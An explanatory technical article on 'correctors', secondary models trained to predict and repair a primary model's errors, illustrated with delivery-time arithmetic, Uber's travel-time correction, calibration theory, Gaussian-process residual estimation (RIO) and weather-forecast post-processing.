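# Models that learn another model's errors: predicting failures and correcting outputs

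## What is a model that learns another model's errors?

A model that learns another model's errors is trained on the mistakes of a model already in use, called the primary model. The primary model may forecast a quantity, classify inputs or write text. Its developers collect cases where the right answer later became known, compare that answer with the primary model's output, and train a second model to recognize the conditions under which the two differ. The resulting system, called a corrector, usually consists of an error detector, which estimates how likely a given output is to be wrong, and a repair rule, which determines what replaces a suspect output.

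Suppose a restaurant platform predicts delivery times with a model that doesn't use weather data. A prediction of 30 minutes is about right on dry evenings, but in rain the couriers slow down and the same order takes 40. A log of predictions, arrival times and rainfall is enough to find this pattern without inspecting the model. A second model fitted to that log will learn that deliveries in rain take ten minutes longer than predicted. On the next wet evening, the platform can add ten minutes to the prediction, warn the customer, or pass the order to a dispatcher.

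Uber has used a system of this kind to correct its travel time estimates. Its routing engine finds the fastest path and adds up the expected driving times of the road segments, but that sum doesn't account for drivers who take another route or look for parking. *DeeprETA* (Hu, Binaykiya and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that uses the hour, place, traffic and type of trip to predict the gap between the engine's estimate and the real travel time. The system then adds the predicted gap to the engine's estimate, which lowered the mean absolute error by 7.8% on held-out trips from autumn 2021. Uber's current system still refines arrival times after routing, according to *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Forecasting with a Graph-Aware Transformer* (Cirit, Luthra and Agrawal, 2026).

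### What the second model predicts

A log of past cases can supply three different training targets, and the choice among them limits what the corrector can do later. The residual is the true value minus the prediction, y − ŷ, with its sign. The size of the error drops the sign, usually as |y − ŷ| or (y − ŷ)². The third target is a label, right or wrong. Hardly any numerical forecast is exactly right, so for numbers the label needs a tolerance. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, set the tolerance at zero for class labels and allow small errors for quantities. With a tolerance of five minutes, four deliveries might look like this:

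| Conditions | Predicted | Actual | Residual | Size of error | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 30 | 31 | +1 | 1 | right |
| Rain | 30 | 40 | +10 | 10 | wrong |
| Heavy rain | 25 | 37 | +12 | 12 | wrong |
| Public holiday, empty roads | 30 | 20 | −10 | 10 | wrong |

The model predicted 30 minutes for both the 40-minute delivery in the rain and the 20-minute delivery on the holiday, so it was off by 10 minutes each time. A perfect model of the error's size would output 10 for both, and a perfect model of the label would output "wrong" for both. Neither output shows whether to correct the prediction to 40 or to 20; only the residual does, because its sign shows whether the prediction was too low or too high.

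However, a model that predicts the residual can miss errors that cancel out. If it is fitted to minimise squared error, it learns the average residual for each kind of case. Suppose that in snow, half of all deliveries arrive ten minutes later than forecast and the other half ten minutes earlier, because some customers cancel and free up couriers. The average residual is then zero, so the corrector leaves every forecast unchanged, although each is off by ten minutes. A model that predicts the size of the error would output 10, which is a good reason for a warning.

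Some software therefore offers several targets. *Error Models*, a documentation page for Novartis's uncertainty-estimation package UNIQUE, lists the absolute, squared and plain differences. It labels the plain difference "unsigned", although it is the only one of the three that keeps its sign. Names in this field are unreliable, so it is safer to check the formula.

For a classifier, the natural target is a label marking each answer right or wrong. In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) run an image classifier on held-out images, label each answer 1 if it matches the true class and 0 if it doesn't, and train a second network to predict that label from the image alone. For numerical tasks, they propose predicting the absolute error instead. Knowing that an answer is wrong is enough to correct it when there are only two classes, but with ten classes, nine possible answers remain.

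For a classifier, the counterpart to the size of the error is the loss, the penalty given to its probabilities once the true class is known. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan, 2025) calls estimating this loss in advance "loss prediction". It points out that a classifier already supplies one estimate, the entropy of its probabilities, which measures how widely they spread over the classes. A second model is useful only if it predicts the loss better than this entropy does.

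### What happens to the suspect output

The mildest response is to flag the output for review or to withhold it. Withholding is called abstention or the reject option, and Hendrickx and colleagues trace its study to papers by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. They distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. In ambiguity rejection, the primary model cannot recover the right relation between inputs and outputs in some region, perhaps because the inputs lack a deciding fact, as when one kitchen's cooking times vary for no recorded reason. In novelty rejection, the input is unlike anything in the training data, such as the first order from a town the platform has just entered. Abstention lowers coverage, the share of inputs on which the system gives an answer. (For forecasts that come as a range, coverage means the share of true values that fall inside the range.) It also requires someone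 to receive the flag, such as the doctor in Totakura and Chakraborty's example who steps in when an automated diagnosis is likely to be wrong.

A corrector can also adjust the output by adding the estimated residual r̂ to the original prediction ŷ. This helps only when r̂ has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true residual. For the delivery that came ten minutes late, any correction between 0 and +20 minutes reduces the error. A correction of +25 leaves the forecast 15 minutes too long, and a correction of −10 doubles the original error. Biswas, Elahi and colleagues (2026), who correct time-series forecasts in *One Step Closer to Ground Truth*, warn of this problem and multiply the estimated residual by a factor between 0 and 1 before applying it.

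The remaining option is to hand the case to another model or a person. Handing it to a person is called learning to defer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits early versions to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, and distinguishes the approach from plain abstention because its designers usually model the expert's performance as well. Handing the case to a larger model is called a cascade. A small model handles every query first, and, in the definition from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), the system forwards the queries on which the small model's confidence is low.

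A small model's low confidence is a poor guide to which questions a larger model should answer if the larger model fails on the same ones. *Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with two Qwen3 language models on multiple-choice questions. The small model got 61.8% right. Handing every question to the larger one corrected 12.4% of the answers and made another 5.3% wrong that had been right, which raised accuracy to 68.9%. When only half the questions could be handed over, choosing them with a detector of the small model's errors gave 68.1%. Choosing them by the estimated chance of correcting an answer minus the chance of spoiling one gave 69.4%, better than handing over everything. These figures need some caution, because the paper also reports rates of fixes per call that are impossible given its own totals. Whatever the exact margins, the value of handing over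 a question depends on the larger model's errors as well as the small one's.

### Where the idea came from

*Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) proposed training a model on the behaviour of other models. Practitioners now call this stacking and mostly use it to combine several models, training a further model to weigh their predictions. Wolpert also described a version for a single model, meant to estimate that model's error and correct for it.

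The procedure leaves out one training example at a time, trains the primary model on the rest, and records the error in its guess for the left-out example. These errors become the second model's targets. Its inputs are the original inputs and the offset from each one to its nearest neighbour among the remaining examples. For a new case, the primary model, now trained on all the examples, makes a guess, and the second model estimates the error in it. Wolpert defined error as guess minus truth, the reverse of the residual, so he subtracted the estimated error from the guess. He subtracted only half of it, "just to be conservative". This fraction is adjustable, and setting it to zero leaves the primary model's guess unchanged.

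An out-of-fold residual is a primary model's error on an example outside its training data. Using these residuals matters because a model's errors on its own training examples tend to be smaller than its errors on new examples.

Wolpert tested the method on a simple primary model that joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. Over 1,000 random cubic curves, the squared error of the uncorrected model averaged 1.9 times that of the corrected one. For sums of sine waves and exponentials, the ratio was 2.0. These conditions favoured the method because straight lines always cut across a smooth bend on the same side, which makes the errors regular, and the data contained no noise to hide the pattern.

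Ginzburg and Horn presented a corrector for forecasts in *Combined Neural Networks for Time Series Analysis* at the 1993 NIPS conference. Their primary network predicted each year's sunspot activity from the previous twelve years. After training it, they fitted a secondary network, a linear regression, to predict its next residual from the previous eleven. They then added the predicted residual to the primary forecast. On 35 later years, this correction reduced the error by more than 10% for four of five primary networks and by 8% for the fifth.

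Ginzburg and Horn also tested an alternative, a single larger network with the linear part built in and everything trained together. At the better of two training speeds, its test error was 0.068, compared with 0.072 for the primary network alone and 0.062 for the two-step system. The trial was small, with one series and 35 test years, but the design is still used. Biswas and colleagues freeze one transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and train a second on its residuals.

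Gradient boosting, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 1999, looks much the same on paper. It builds a prediction as a sum of many small models, usually decision trees, and fits each new tree to what the sum so far has left unexplained:

F₍ₘ₊₁₎(x) = F₍ₘ₎(x) + h₍ₘ₎(x), with h₍ₘ₎ fitted to y − F₍ₘ₎(x).

All these stages belong to one training run, and the early trees aren't meant to be used on their own. A corrector, by contrast, starts from a finished model that is already in use. The corrector's developers may be unable to retrain that model, or there may be nothing to retrain, as with Uber's rule-based routing engine. The corrector can also use information that the primary model never received, such as the rain.

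A corrector can be trained by boosting. Uber used a set of boosted-tree models before it adopted a neural network, and in the comparison by Hu and colleagues, these models cut the routing engine's mean absolute error by 5.1%.

### Terms for judging a corrector

In an example with 100 deliveries, 20 miss the predicted time by more than five minutes. An error detector flags 25 deliveries, and 15 of those are real misses. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of misses it catches, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. If the platform withholds the 25 flagged predictions, it still issues the other 75, so coverage falls to 75%. Five of those 75 are misses, so the error rate among issued predictions falls from 20% to about 7%.

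Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. The same detector raises a false alarm on 10 of the 80 good predictions, or one in eight. If the primary model improved until only 1% of its predictions missed, and the detector still caught three in four misses and raised a false alarm on one in eight good predictions, then among 10,000 deliveries the detector would flag 75 misses and more than 1,200 good predictions. Its precision would drop to about 6%.

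Both figures also change with the threshold for raising a flag. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a detector ranks a random error as more suspect than a random correct output. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose two errors receive suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct outputs receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The error has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of an error and a correct output, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The standard baseline for classifiers is softmax confidence, the highest class probability that the classifier reports. Outputs with lower confidence are treated as more suspect.

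AUROC measures only ranking, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Calibration measures whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. If a detector is calibrated, about 10 of 50 deliveries given a 20% chance of a miss should miss. A detector that assigned 20% to all 100 deliveries would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and it would be useless for choosing which deliveries to check.

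For numerical forecasts, Cirit and colleagues describe calibration error as systematic error, such as predictions that are consistently too high, and contrast it with resolution, the share of real variation that the forecasts explain. Systematic errors can cancel out in an average. If a quarter of deliveries fall on wet days and arrive nine minutes later than forecast, and the rest arrive three minutes earlier, the mean residual is zero even though the forecasts are wrong on both wet and dry days.

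A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training data. A corrector whose training data includes few rainy evenings may base its corrections on the street names that happened to appear on those evenings. It might cut the average error from 8 minutes to 2 on the deliveries in its training log but raise it from 8 to 9 on the next month's. Testing the corrector on cases not used in training is the only way to detect this.

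Even a corrector that passes such a check can fail under distribution shift, a difference between training and use in the inputs or in how the answers relate to them. Hu and colleagues report that at Uber, arrival times for a drive to a restaurant and a drive to collect a passenger differ markedly even when the shortest path is the same, so a correction learned on one kind of trip may not suit the other. On the delivery platform, couriers might switch from bicycles to vans, so that rain delays an order by three minutes instead of ten. If the primary model predicts 30 minutes, the corrector still raises the prediction to 40, but the order arrives after 33, so the correction increases the error from three minutes to seven.

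## When do a model's errors contain anything to learn?

A corrector can remove only the part of an error that it can predict from the information it has. For example, a corrector with rainfall data can predict that orders will run late on a wet evening, but not which courier will get a flat tyre. For squared error, a short calculation separates the predictable part from the rest and shows when a correction helps.

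### Splitting the squared error

Let r be the residual, z the information available to the corrector, and g(z) the amount it adds to the prediction. The error left afterwards is r − g(z). Let m(z) = E[r | z] be the average residual among cases with the same z, where E stands for an average. The remaining error then has two parts:

r − g(z) = [r − m(z)] + [m(z) − g(z)].

Squaring this gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The product averages to zero, because among cases with the same z the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero. Therefore

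E[(r − g(z))²] = E[(r − m(z))²] + E[(m(z) − g(z))²].

Setting g to zero gives E[r²] = E[(r − m(z))²] + E[m(z)²]. Combining the two equations gives

E[(r − g(z))²] = E[r²] − E[m(z)²] + E[(m(z) − g(z))²].

The error after correction is the original error, minus its learnable part, plus the corrector's estimation error. A correction helps only if the learnable part is larger than the estimation error.

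Suppose a delivery platform's orders arrive an average of nine minutes later than predicted on wet days and three minutes earlier on dry days, and a quarter of all orders come on wet days. The learnable part of the mean squared error is 0.25 × 81 + 0.75 × 9 = 27. If individual orders also vary around these averages with a variance of 36, the original error is 63. The corrector uses the average residual for each kind of day, taken from a log of 9 wet-day and 27 dry-day deliveries. The average of n residuals has an expected squared error of 36/n, so the estimation error is 0.25 × 36/9 + 0.75 × 36/27 = 2. The correction lowers the total error from 63 to 36 + 2 = 38.

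Now suppose the platform adds weather data to the primary model, after which wet-day orders arrive only two minutes late and dry-day orders arrive on time. The same kind of corrector, fitted to another 36 deliveries, now makes the forecasts worse:

| | Primary model without weather | Primary model with weather |
|---|---|---|
| Original error | 63 | 37 |
| Learnable part | 27 | 1 |
| Corrector's estimation error | 2 | 2 |
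| Corrected error | 38 | 38 |

With 72 deliveries in the log, the estimation error would fall to 1 and the second correction would break even.

In simulations, Zhou (2026, *Black-Box Assisted Regression*) found gains and losses of this kind, measuring error against the noise-free truth. With one input and 20 labelled examples, a correction cut a poor model's squared error from 0.64 to 0.086 but raised a perfect model's from 0 to 0.034. With twenty inputs and 100 examples, it raised even a poor model's error, from 0.994 to 1.026.

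A theorem in the same paper shows why the number of inputs matters. Up to a constant factor, the lowest error that any method can guarantee is

min{δ², n^(−2β/(2β+d))},

where δ² bounds the primary model's squared error, n is the number of labelled examples, d the number of inputs, and β the smoothness of the residual. The second term is the cost of learning the residual from data. For β = 1 and 100 examples, it is about 0.05 with one input and 0.66 with twenty. Giving a corrector more inputs can therefore backfire when labels are scarce.

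### Where learnable error comes from

The most obvious source of learnable errors is an input that the primary model never received. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier and also has doctors' observations and patients' histories. In *When Do Corrective Features Help?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on six pretrained forecasting models, which they ran without side information such as promotions or expected wind and solar output. Correctors that used this information cut every model's average error, by 6% to 27%.

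Having the right data wasn't always enough. For German electricity prices, a language model proposed new variables for the corrector, including renewable generation divided by total load. Variables of this kind removed much more error than the raw data did. For weekly sales data from the M5 forecasting competition, nothing helped reliably because the residuals had no stable pattern.

Errors can also be learnable because the primary model is too simple. A straight line fitted to a curve is too high in some ranges and too low in others, and a more flexible model can learn where. Statisticians use this to test whether a model fits. In *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models* (2015), Shah and Bühlmann fit a linear model and then train another method, such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees), to predict its residuals. If the linear model is adequate, the residuals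 should contain almost nothing the forest can predict. *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (Janková, Shah and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to logistic regression and related models, and *SPARK* (2026) extends it to black-box learners. A developer could run such a test before building a corrector.

Sometimes a model's form is flexible enough, but training stops short of the best fit. In *Deep Residual Error and Bag-of-Tricks Learning for Gravitational Wave Surrogate Modeling*, Fragkouli, Nousi and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate a slow physical model of merging black holes. They then trained second networks, with the same design and inputs, to predict the first networks' errors. This cut the squared error in the wave's phase more than fivefold, from 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.93 × 10⁻⁹. A single network with layers twice as wide could in principle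 represent the sum of both networks, but it did no better than the original when trained, so the limit was in the training.

The second network reduced the error in the wave's amplitude by only 2%. The data came from a formula-based model and contained almost no noise, so nearly all of the residual was learnable in principle. In terms of the identity, the second network's estimation error was almost as large as the residual it was meant to remove.

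A corrector can also learn from data collected after the primary model was trained, because the world may have changed since then. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) compares a corrector fitted once with one that keeps updating as outcomes arrive. Where the primary forecasts were weak, the fixed corrector achieved only a fraction of the gain that the updating corrector did.

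The primary model may also have minimised a different loss from the one its users care about. A model trained on absolute error predicts the median. If three-quarters of orders take 30 minutes and the rest take 50, the median is 30 but the mean is 35. Adding five minutes to every forecast lowers the mean squared error from 100 to 75, even though the model had already minimised the loss it was trained on. The same change raises the mean absolute error from 5 minutes to 7.5, so whether it counts as a correction depends on which error the user cares about.

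The remaining term, E[(r − m(z))²], is noise, and it was 36 in both delivery examples. Some of it may become learnable if the corrector receives more information, such as the number of cooks on duty. But if couriers press the "delivered" button a few minutes early or late at random, no input will predict the resulting label errors, and no corrector can remove them. Systematic mistakes in the labels are more dangerous. If couriers always press the button late when it rains, the corrector will learn to predict the late press, and this will look like an improvement in a test on the same log.

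Noise also makes the learnable part harder to estimate, because the estimation error in the example grows in proportion to the variance. *Robust Residual Correction via Selective Deployment for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) warns that when the residuals are noisy, correcting every forecast can harm those that were already accurate.

### Why not improve the primary model instead?

Two models with the same inputs and feedback have the same information to learn from, so if a second model can predict the first model's errors, perhaps the first should have avoided them. *Can you build a machine learning model to monitor another model?* (2021), a post by Evidently AI, a company that makes monitoring software, presents this objection as a dilemma. Either the data holds too little signal, so the errors have no pattern for the second model to find, or the first model is too simple to use the signal,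 and its developers should train a better one.

Altair's *using ai to predict machine learning model accuracy* makes the stronger claim that a second regression can predict the size of the errors but not the errors themselves, because it will just return their average, zero. This is true for a least-squares line refitted to its own residuals with the same inputs, but the random forest test shows that it is not true in general. However, if a forest can predict a linear model's residuals, a developer could also replace the linear model with a forest.

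The objection applies only when someone can retrain the primary model and has the data to do it. Evidently AI itself makes exceptions for models that a third party owns or that regulation prevents anyone from changing. A corrector leaves a regulated model untouched, though the combined system may need its own approval. Cost can also rule out retraining. Wang and colleagues describe retailers that forecast hundreds of thousands of product series with one model and can't fine-tune it for each. A correction layer is far smaller than such a model, and operators can remove it if it fails.

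A shortage of labels is another reason to keep the primary model. Zhou used CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, to sort pictures into 100 classes. CLIP got 59.4% right without further training. With 2,000 labelled pictures, a new classifier trained from scratch got 57.2% right, while CLIP with a correction to its scores got 66.7%. With 100 labelled pictures, the new classifier got 2.1% right and the corrected CLIP got 59.8%, hardly better than CLIP alone.

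Old models can also contain knowledge that a new one would have to relearn. *Machine Learning for Postprocessing Ensemble Streamflow Forecasts* (2021) compares three ways of simulating the flow at a gauge on the Susquehanna River in the United States. A physical model underestimated the flow by 13%. A neural network trained from scratch was more accurate, and a network that corrected the physical model was the most accurate. At this one gauge, the objection's remedy of a better primary model helped less than correcting the old one.

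Wang and colleagues test the objection more directly in their forecasting experiments. They fine-tuned the output layer of each primary model and found that a corrector still reduced the remaining error. The corrector had an advantage in that comparison because it used side information that the primary models lacked. But giving the primary models this information wasn't a reliable substitute for the corrector. It hardly changed the forecasts of one model, Toto, and could make those of another, Moirai-2.0, much worse.

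The objection holds when the developers control the primary model, have the resources to retrain it, and would give the corrector no new inputs or labels. Even then, a second network may be the easiest way to reach a better fit, as in the gravitational-wave study. The developers should still try changing the first network, because in that study splitting the input range between two networks cut the phase error by more than half without a corrector. If the primary model is bad enough, it may be better to discard it. In Zhou's simulation with twenty inputs, correction raised the error from 0.994 to 1.026, while a new model trained on the same 100 examples had an error of 0.489.

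### Calibration and the post-processing gap

For classifiers, a theorem describes how much error good training leaves for the most limited kind of corrector, one that sees only the primary model's output. Let f be the predicted probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The residual is y − f. With z = f, the learnable part m(f) is how often the event happens when the model predicts f, minus f. For a calibrated model this difference is zero, so a corrector that sees only f can't lower the model's squared error.

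Real models are never perfectly calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, therefore ask how much a simple adjustment could gain. They allow any adjustment η(f) that varies gradually: between two predictions, it may differ by no more than the predictions do. The post-processing gap, pGap, is the largest reduction in squared error that such an adjustment can achieve. The smooth calibration error, smCE, is the largest value of E[(y − f)η(f)] over gradual functions η with values between −1 and 1. It measures how strongly the residuals follow the predictions. The theorem links the two:

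smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 smCE.

The proof is short. Adding η to the prediction reduces the squared error by 2E[(y − f)η(f)] − E[η(f)²]. The first term is at most 2 smCE and the second only lowers the total, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, take the η that attains smCE and shrink it by multiplying it by smCE. The first term becomes 2 smCE² and the second is at most smCE², so the reduction is at least smCE². (If an adjusted prediction falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearest end only helps.)

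Suppose a model gives every order a 70% chance of arriving on time, but only 60% arrive on time. The smooth calibration error is 0.1. Lowering every prediction to 60% reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.24, and this gain of 0.01 equals the lower bound.

Błasiok and colleagues use the theorem to suggest why large modern networks are often well calibrated. A network can make a gradual adjustment to its predictions with a few extra layers, so if such an adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, further training or a slightly deeper network should already have made it. The argument is heuristic and applies to the loss on new data. Earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly but were still badly calibrated on new images.

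Logistic regression lacks this flexibility. In one of the paper's examples, one class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of either class is 50% throughout the overlap, but logistic regression must fit a rising curve there. It is miscalibrated even at its lowest possible loss, so a simple corrector can improve it. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) uses the post-processing gap to identify training methods that do guarantee small calibration error.

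A corrector may still have something to learn when the gap is small. For example, a model that gives every order the same, average chance of being late is calibrated, but a corrector with access to rain data can still improve its predictions. Gollakota and colleagues extend the link to correctors that see the inputs. They show that a second model can beat a classifier's own estimate of its loss only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some identifiable group of cases. Anyone who finds such a group can also use it to improve the classifier, which is a mathematical version of the "fix the primary model" objection.

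Training a language model toward a goal other than its original loss can make its confidence less reliable. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered directly. Calibration broke down after instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning, and also when models reasoned step by step before answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar explanation. If training has reached a minimum of the prediction loss, rescaling the model's probabilities can't lower that loss, but reinforcement learning pursues a different goal and can move the model away from that minimum. A simple corrector can then improve the model's confidence,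 for example by lowering it from 70% to 60%, but this doesn't change its answer.

The theorem also depends on the loss. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model with a tiny smooth calibration error can still do as badly as possible under some losses. Suppose half of all events get a forecast of 49% and always happen, and the other half get 51% and never happen. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.005, because no gradual function can treat 49% and 51% very differently. But someone who acts only when the forecast exceeds 50% will always be wrong, and would always be right if the two forecasts were swapped. Adding a little random noise to the forecasts restores a guarantee, but only against competing forecasts that have noise added in the same way.

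Recalibration can make forecasts less useful for decisions. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) applies six standard recalibration methods to language models' forecasts of events and measures how useful the forecasts are to people who must act on them. None of the methods made the forecasts more useful in every case, and many could make them less useful while lowering the calibration error.

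## How does a second model correct a numerical prediction?

A corrector that adds an estimated residual to each prediction also needs a way to tell when there is too little evidence for a correction. *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation* (Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2019) introduced RIO, a method that estimates both the correction and its uncertainty. It works on any trained neural network that outputs a number, without changing the network. The second model in RIO is a Gaussian process, a standard statistical tool for learning a function from examples.

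### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process estimates an unknown value from known values in similar cases. If one delivery arrived late, another from the next street at the same hour was probably late too, but a delivery across the city may have been on time. A function called the kernel turns the similarity of two cases into a covariance, a number that is high when their values tend to rise and fall together and zero when they are unrelated. A common choice is the radial basis function kernel:

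k(a, b) = σ² exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ℓ²).

The signal variance σ² reflects how large the values typically are. The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the covariance falls with distance. Two cases one length scale apart have 61% of the maximum covariance, and two that are three length scales apart have about 1%.

Before seeing any data, a Gaussian process assumes that the values follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and these covariances. It also assumes that each observation contains random noise with variance σₙ². Once some values are known, the rules for normal distributions give the mean and variance of the value in a new case:

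mean = k\*ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ r

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k\*.

Here r is the list of known values, K holds the covariances among the known cases, and k\* holds their covariances with the new case x\*. The identity matrix I adds the noise to each observation's own variance.

With a single known residual, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose the signal variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25, the past residual is +1, and the covariance between the past case and the new one is 0.8. The estimated residual is 0.8 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.64, so a prediction of 30 becomes 30.64. The variance is 1 − 0.8² / 1.25 = 0.488. (This is the uncertainty about the underlying residual. A new measurement would also contain noise, for a total variance of 0.738.)

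If the new case has nothing in common with the past one, the covariance is 0. The correction is then 0 and the variance is 1, the same as before any data arrived. The system uses the primary model's prediction unchanged and reports its maximum uncertainty.

The correction is larger when past cases agree. If a second past case has the same inputs, prediction and residual of +1 as the first, the correction rises to 0.71 and the variance falls to 0.43. If the second residual is −1 instead, the two cancel and the correction is 0, as it should be. But the variance is still 0.43. Its formula doesn't contain the residuals r, so it depends on how many similar cases there are and not on whether their residuals agree.

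Disagreement can raise the reported uncertainty only through σₙ², which is one number for the whole dataset. In the earlier example, where half the deliveries in snow were late and half were early, this kind of Gaussian process would therefore understate the uncertainty in snow and overstate it on dry days.

### How RIO works

RIO first runs the trained network on its training examples and computes the residual for each. It then fits a Gaussian process to these residuals, with a kernel that adds the similarity of the inputs to the similarity of the network's predictions:

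k((x, ŷ), (x′, ŷ′)) = k_in(x, x′) + k_out(ŷ, ŷ′).

The input part can find errors that occur in a particular region, such as one district of a city, and the output part can find errors that depend on the prediction itself, such as when a network's highest predictions are all too high.

Each part has its own signal variance and length scale. RIO chooses these, along with the noise variance, to make the observed residuals as probable as possible. If the residuals have no pattern, the fitted noise variance accounts for most of their variation, and the corrections shrink toward zero.

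For a new case, the network predicts ŷ and the Gaussian process estimates the mean and variance of the residual. RIO adds the mean to ŷ and reports the variance with the corrected value.

In the worked example, the covariance of 0.8 could come from two parts, each with a signal variance of 0.5. Inputs about one length scale apart would contribute 0.3, and identical predictions would contribute 0.5. Because the kernel adds the two parts, RIO leaves the primary model's prediction unchanged only when both the inputs and the prediction are unfamiliar. If an order came from a town absent from the data but the network's prediction matched the earlier one, the covariance would still be 0.5 and RIO would add 0.4.

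An exact Gaussian process becomes slow on large datasets because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples, n. RIO uses an approximation that summarises the data with m representative points, which reduces the time to the order of nm². Qiu and colleagues used 50 points in their main tests.

RIO learns from the network's errors on the data the network was trained on, rather than from out-of-fold residuals, so its corrections and its reported uncertainty may both be too small.

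### What the tests found

Qiu and colleagues tested RIO on twelve real-world datasets, using 100 random splits for each of eleven datasets and ten runs for the twelfth. RIO had a lower average error than the original network on all twelve, and it was the best method or tied for best on ten.

They also removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, on a dataset about yachts and one about the energy use of buildings:

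| Method | Yachts | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 2.30 | 1.03 |
| RIO | 1.46 | 0.70 |
| Residuals predicted from inputs only | 2.03 | 0.79 |
| Residuals predicted from network's output only | 1.88 | 0.80 |
| True value predicted from inputs and network's output | 1.58 | 0.76 |
| True value predicted from network's output only | 1.86 | 0.88 |
| True value predicted from inputs only | 4.42 | 2.13 |

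The last row shows a Gaussian process that does not use the network, and it did far worse than the network alone. Adding the network's output to its inputs reduced its error on the yacht data from 4.42 to 1.58, close to RIO's 1.46. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining the inputs with the network's prediction. Predicting the residual instead of the true value added a smaller improvement.

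According to Qiu and colleagues, learning residuals works better because a neural network can capture complicated patterns that a Gaussian process with a simple kernel would treat as noise. Subtracting the network's predictions removes those patterns and leaves an easier function to learn. The clearest case was a dataset with 384 input variables, where the Gaussian process alone had an error of 52, the network 1.17 and RIO 0.88. By the same reasoning, a badly trained network can introduce complicated errors of its own and make the residuals harder to learn than the original values.

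Replacing the network sometimes worked better than correcting it. For ratings of red wine, RIO reduced the network's error from 0.691 to 0.672, but the Gaussian process alone had an error of 0.642.

In a larger test with about 172,000 images, the primary model was a pretrained network that estimates people's ages from photographs. RIO reduced its mean absolute error from 7.43 years to 6.35. RIO's 95% intervals contained 94% of the true ages, but its 68% intervals contained 75%, so the 68% intervals were too wide. The intervals depend on the Gaussian process's assumptions, and their coverage is not guaranteed.

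### Time series

When predictions follow one another in time, the latest residuals can help predict the next ones. Biswas and colleagues built a corrector that takes the last 192 measurements and has the primary model forecast the second 96 from the first 96. Comparing these forecasts with the actual measurements gives 96 recent residuals, which a second network uses to forecast the next ones. For later windows, the second network's own forecasts replace the missing residuals, so its errors can accumulate.

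Adding the full correction sometimes raised the mean squared error while lowering the mean absolute error. In 96-step forecasts from hourly data on an electricity transformer, the squared error rose from 0.386 to 0.400 and the absolute error fell from 0.405 to 0.335. With 15-minute data, the squared error rose from 0.334 to 0.342 and the absolute error fell from 0.368 to 0.308. This can happen when a corrector improves most forecasts slightly but makes a few much worse, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Biswas and colleagues had trained the second network with the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less severely than squared error does.

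They then multiplied every correction by 0.05 and reported much larger gains, including a fall in squared error from 0.148 to 0.017 on electricity consumption. These gains aren't credible, because even a perfect residual forecast, multiplied by 0.05, would leave 95% of each error and about 90% of the squared error.

Scaling can in principle improve a residual forecast that is far too large, but the paper's own results rule out that explanation here. Without scaling, the corrected error on the same data was 0.114, which limits how large the residual forecasts can have been. Scaling forecasts of that size by 0.05 could not have brought the squared error below about 0.12. Biswas and colleagues also chose the factor by comparing results on the same 32 benchmark settings that they used to report its success. The smaller reductions that Wang and colleagues achieved with side information are a more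 realistic guide to what correction can do for time series.

### Weather forecasts

Meteorologists have corrected the output of physical weather models since the early 1970s. The classical method, model output statistics, uses linear regression to relate the temperatures or winds measured at a place to the model's forecasts for it. Weather forecasts suit this kind of correction because observations arrive within hours and rebuilding the physical models for each location is impractical.

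Peduto, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Observation-driven correction of numerical weather prediction for marine winds*, compared a regression of this kind with a transformer called ORCA. Both correct wind forecasts over the Atlantic from the Global Forecast System (GFS), a physical model run by the US weather service. ORCA receives the latest measurements from ships, buoys and coastal stations, together with the GFS forecasts for the same places. It learns which of these recent errors matter for a new location. The data covered April 2015 to September 2024, and the researchers tested on the last tenth of it. They measured the error in metres per second, counting mistakes in both speed and direction:

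| Hours ahead | GFS | Linear regression | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.82 | 1.51 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 2.43 |
| 24 | 3.15 | 2.88 | 2.62 |
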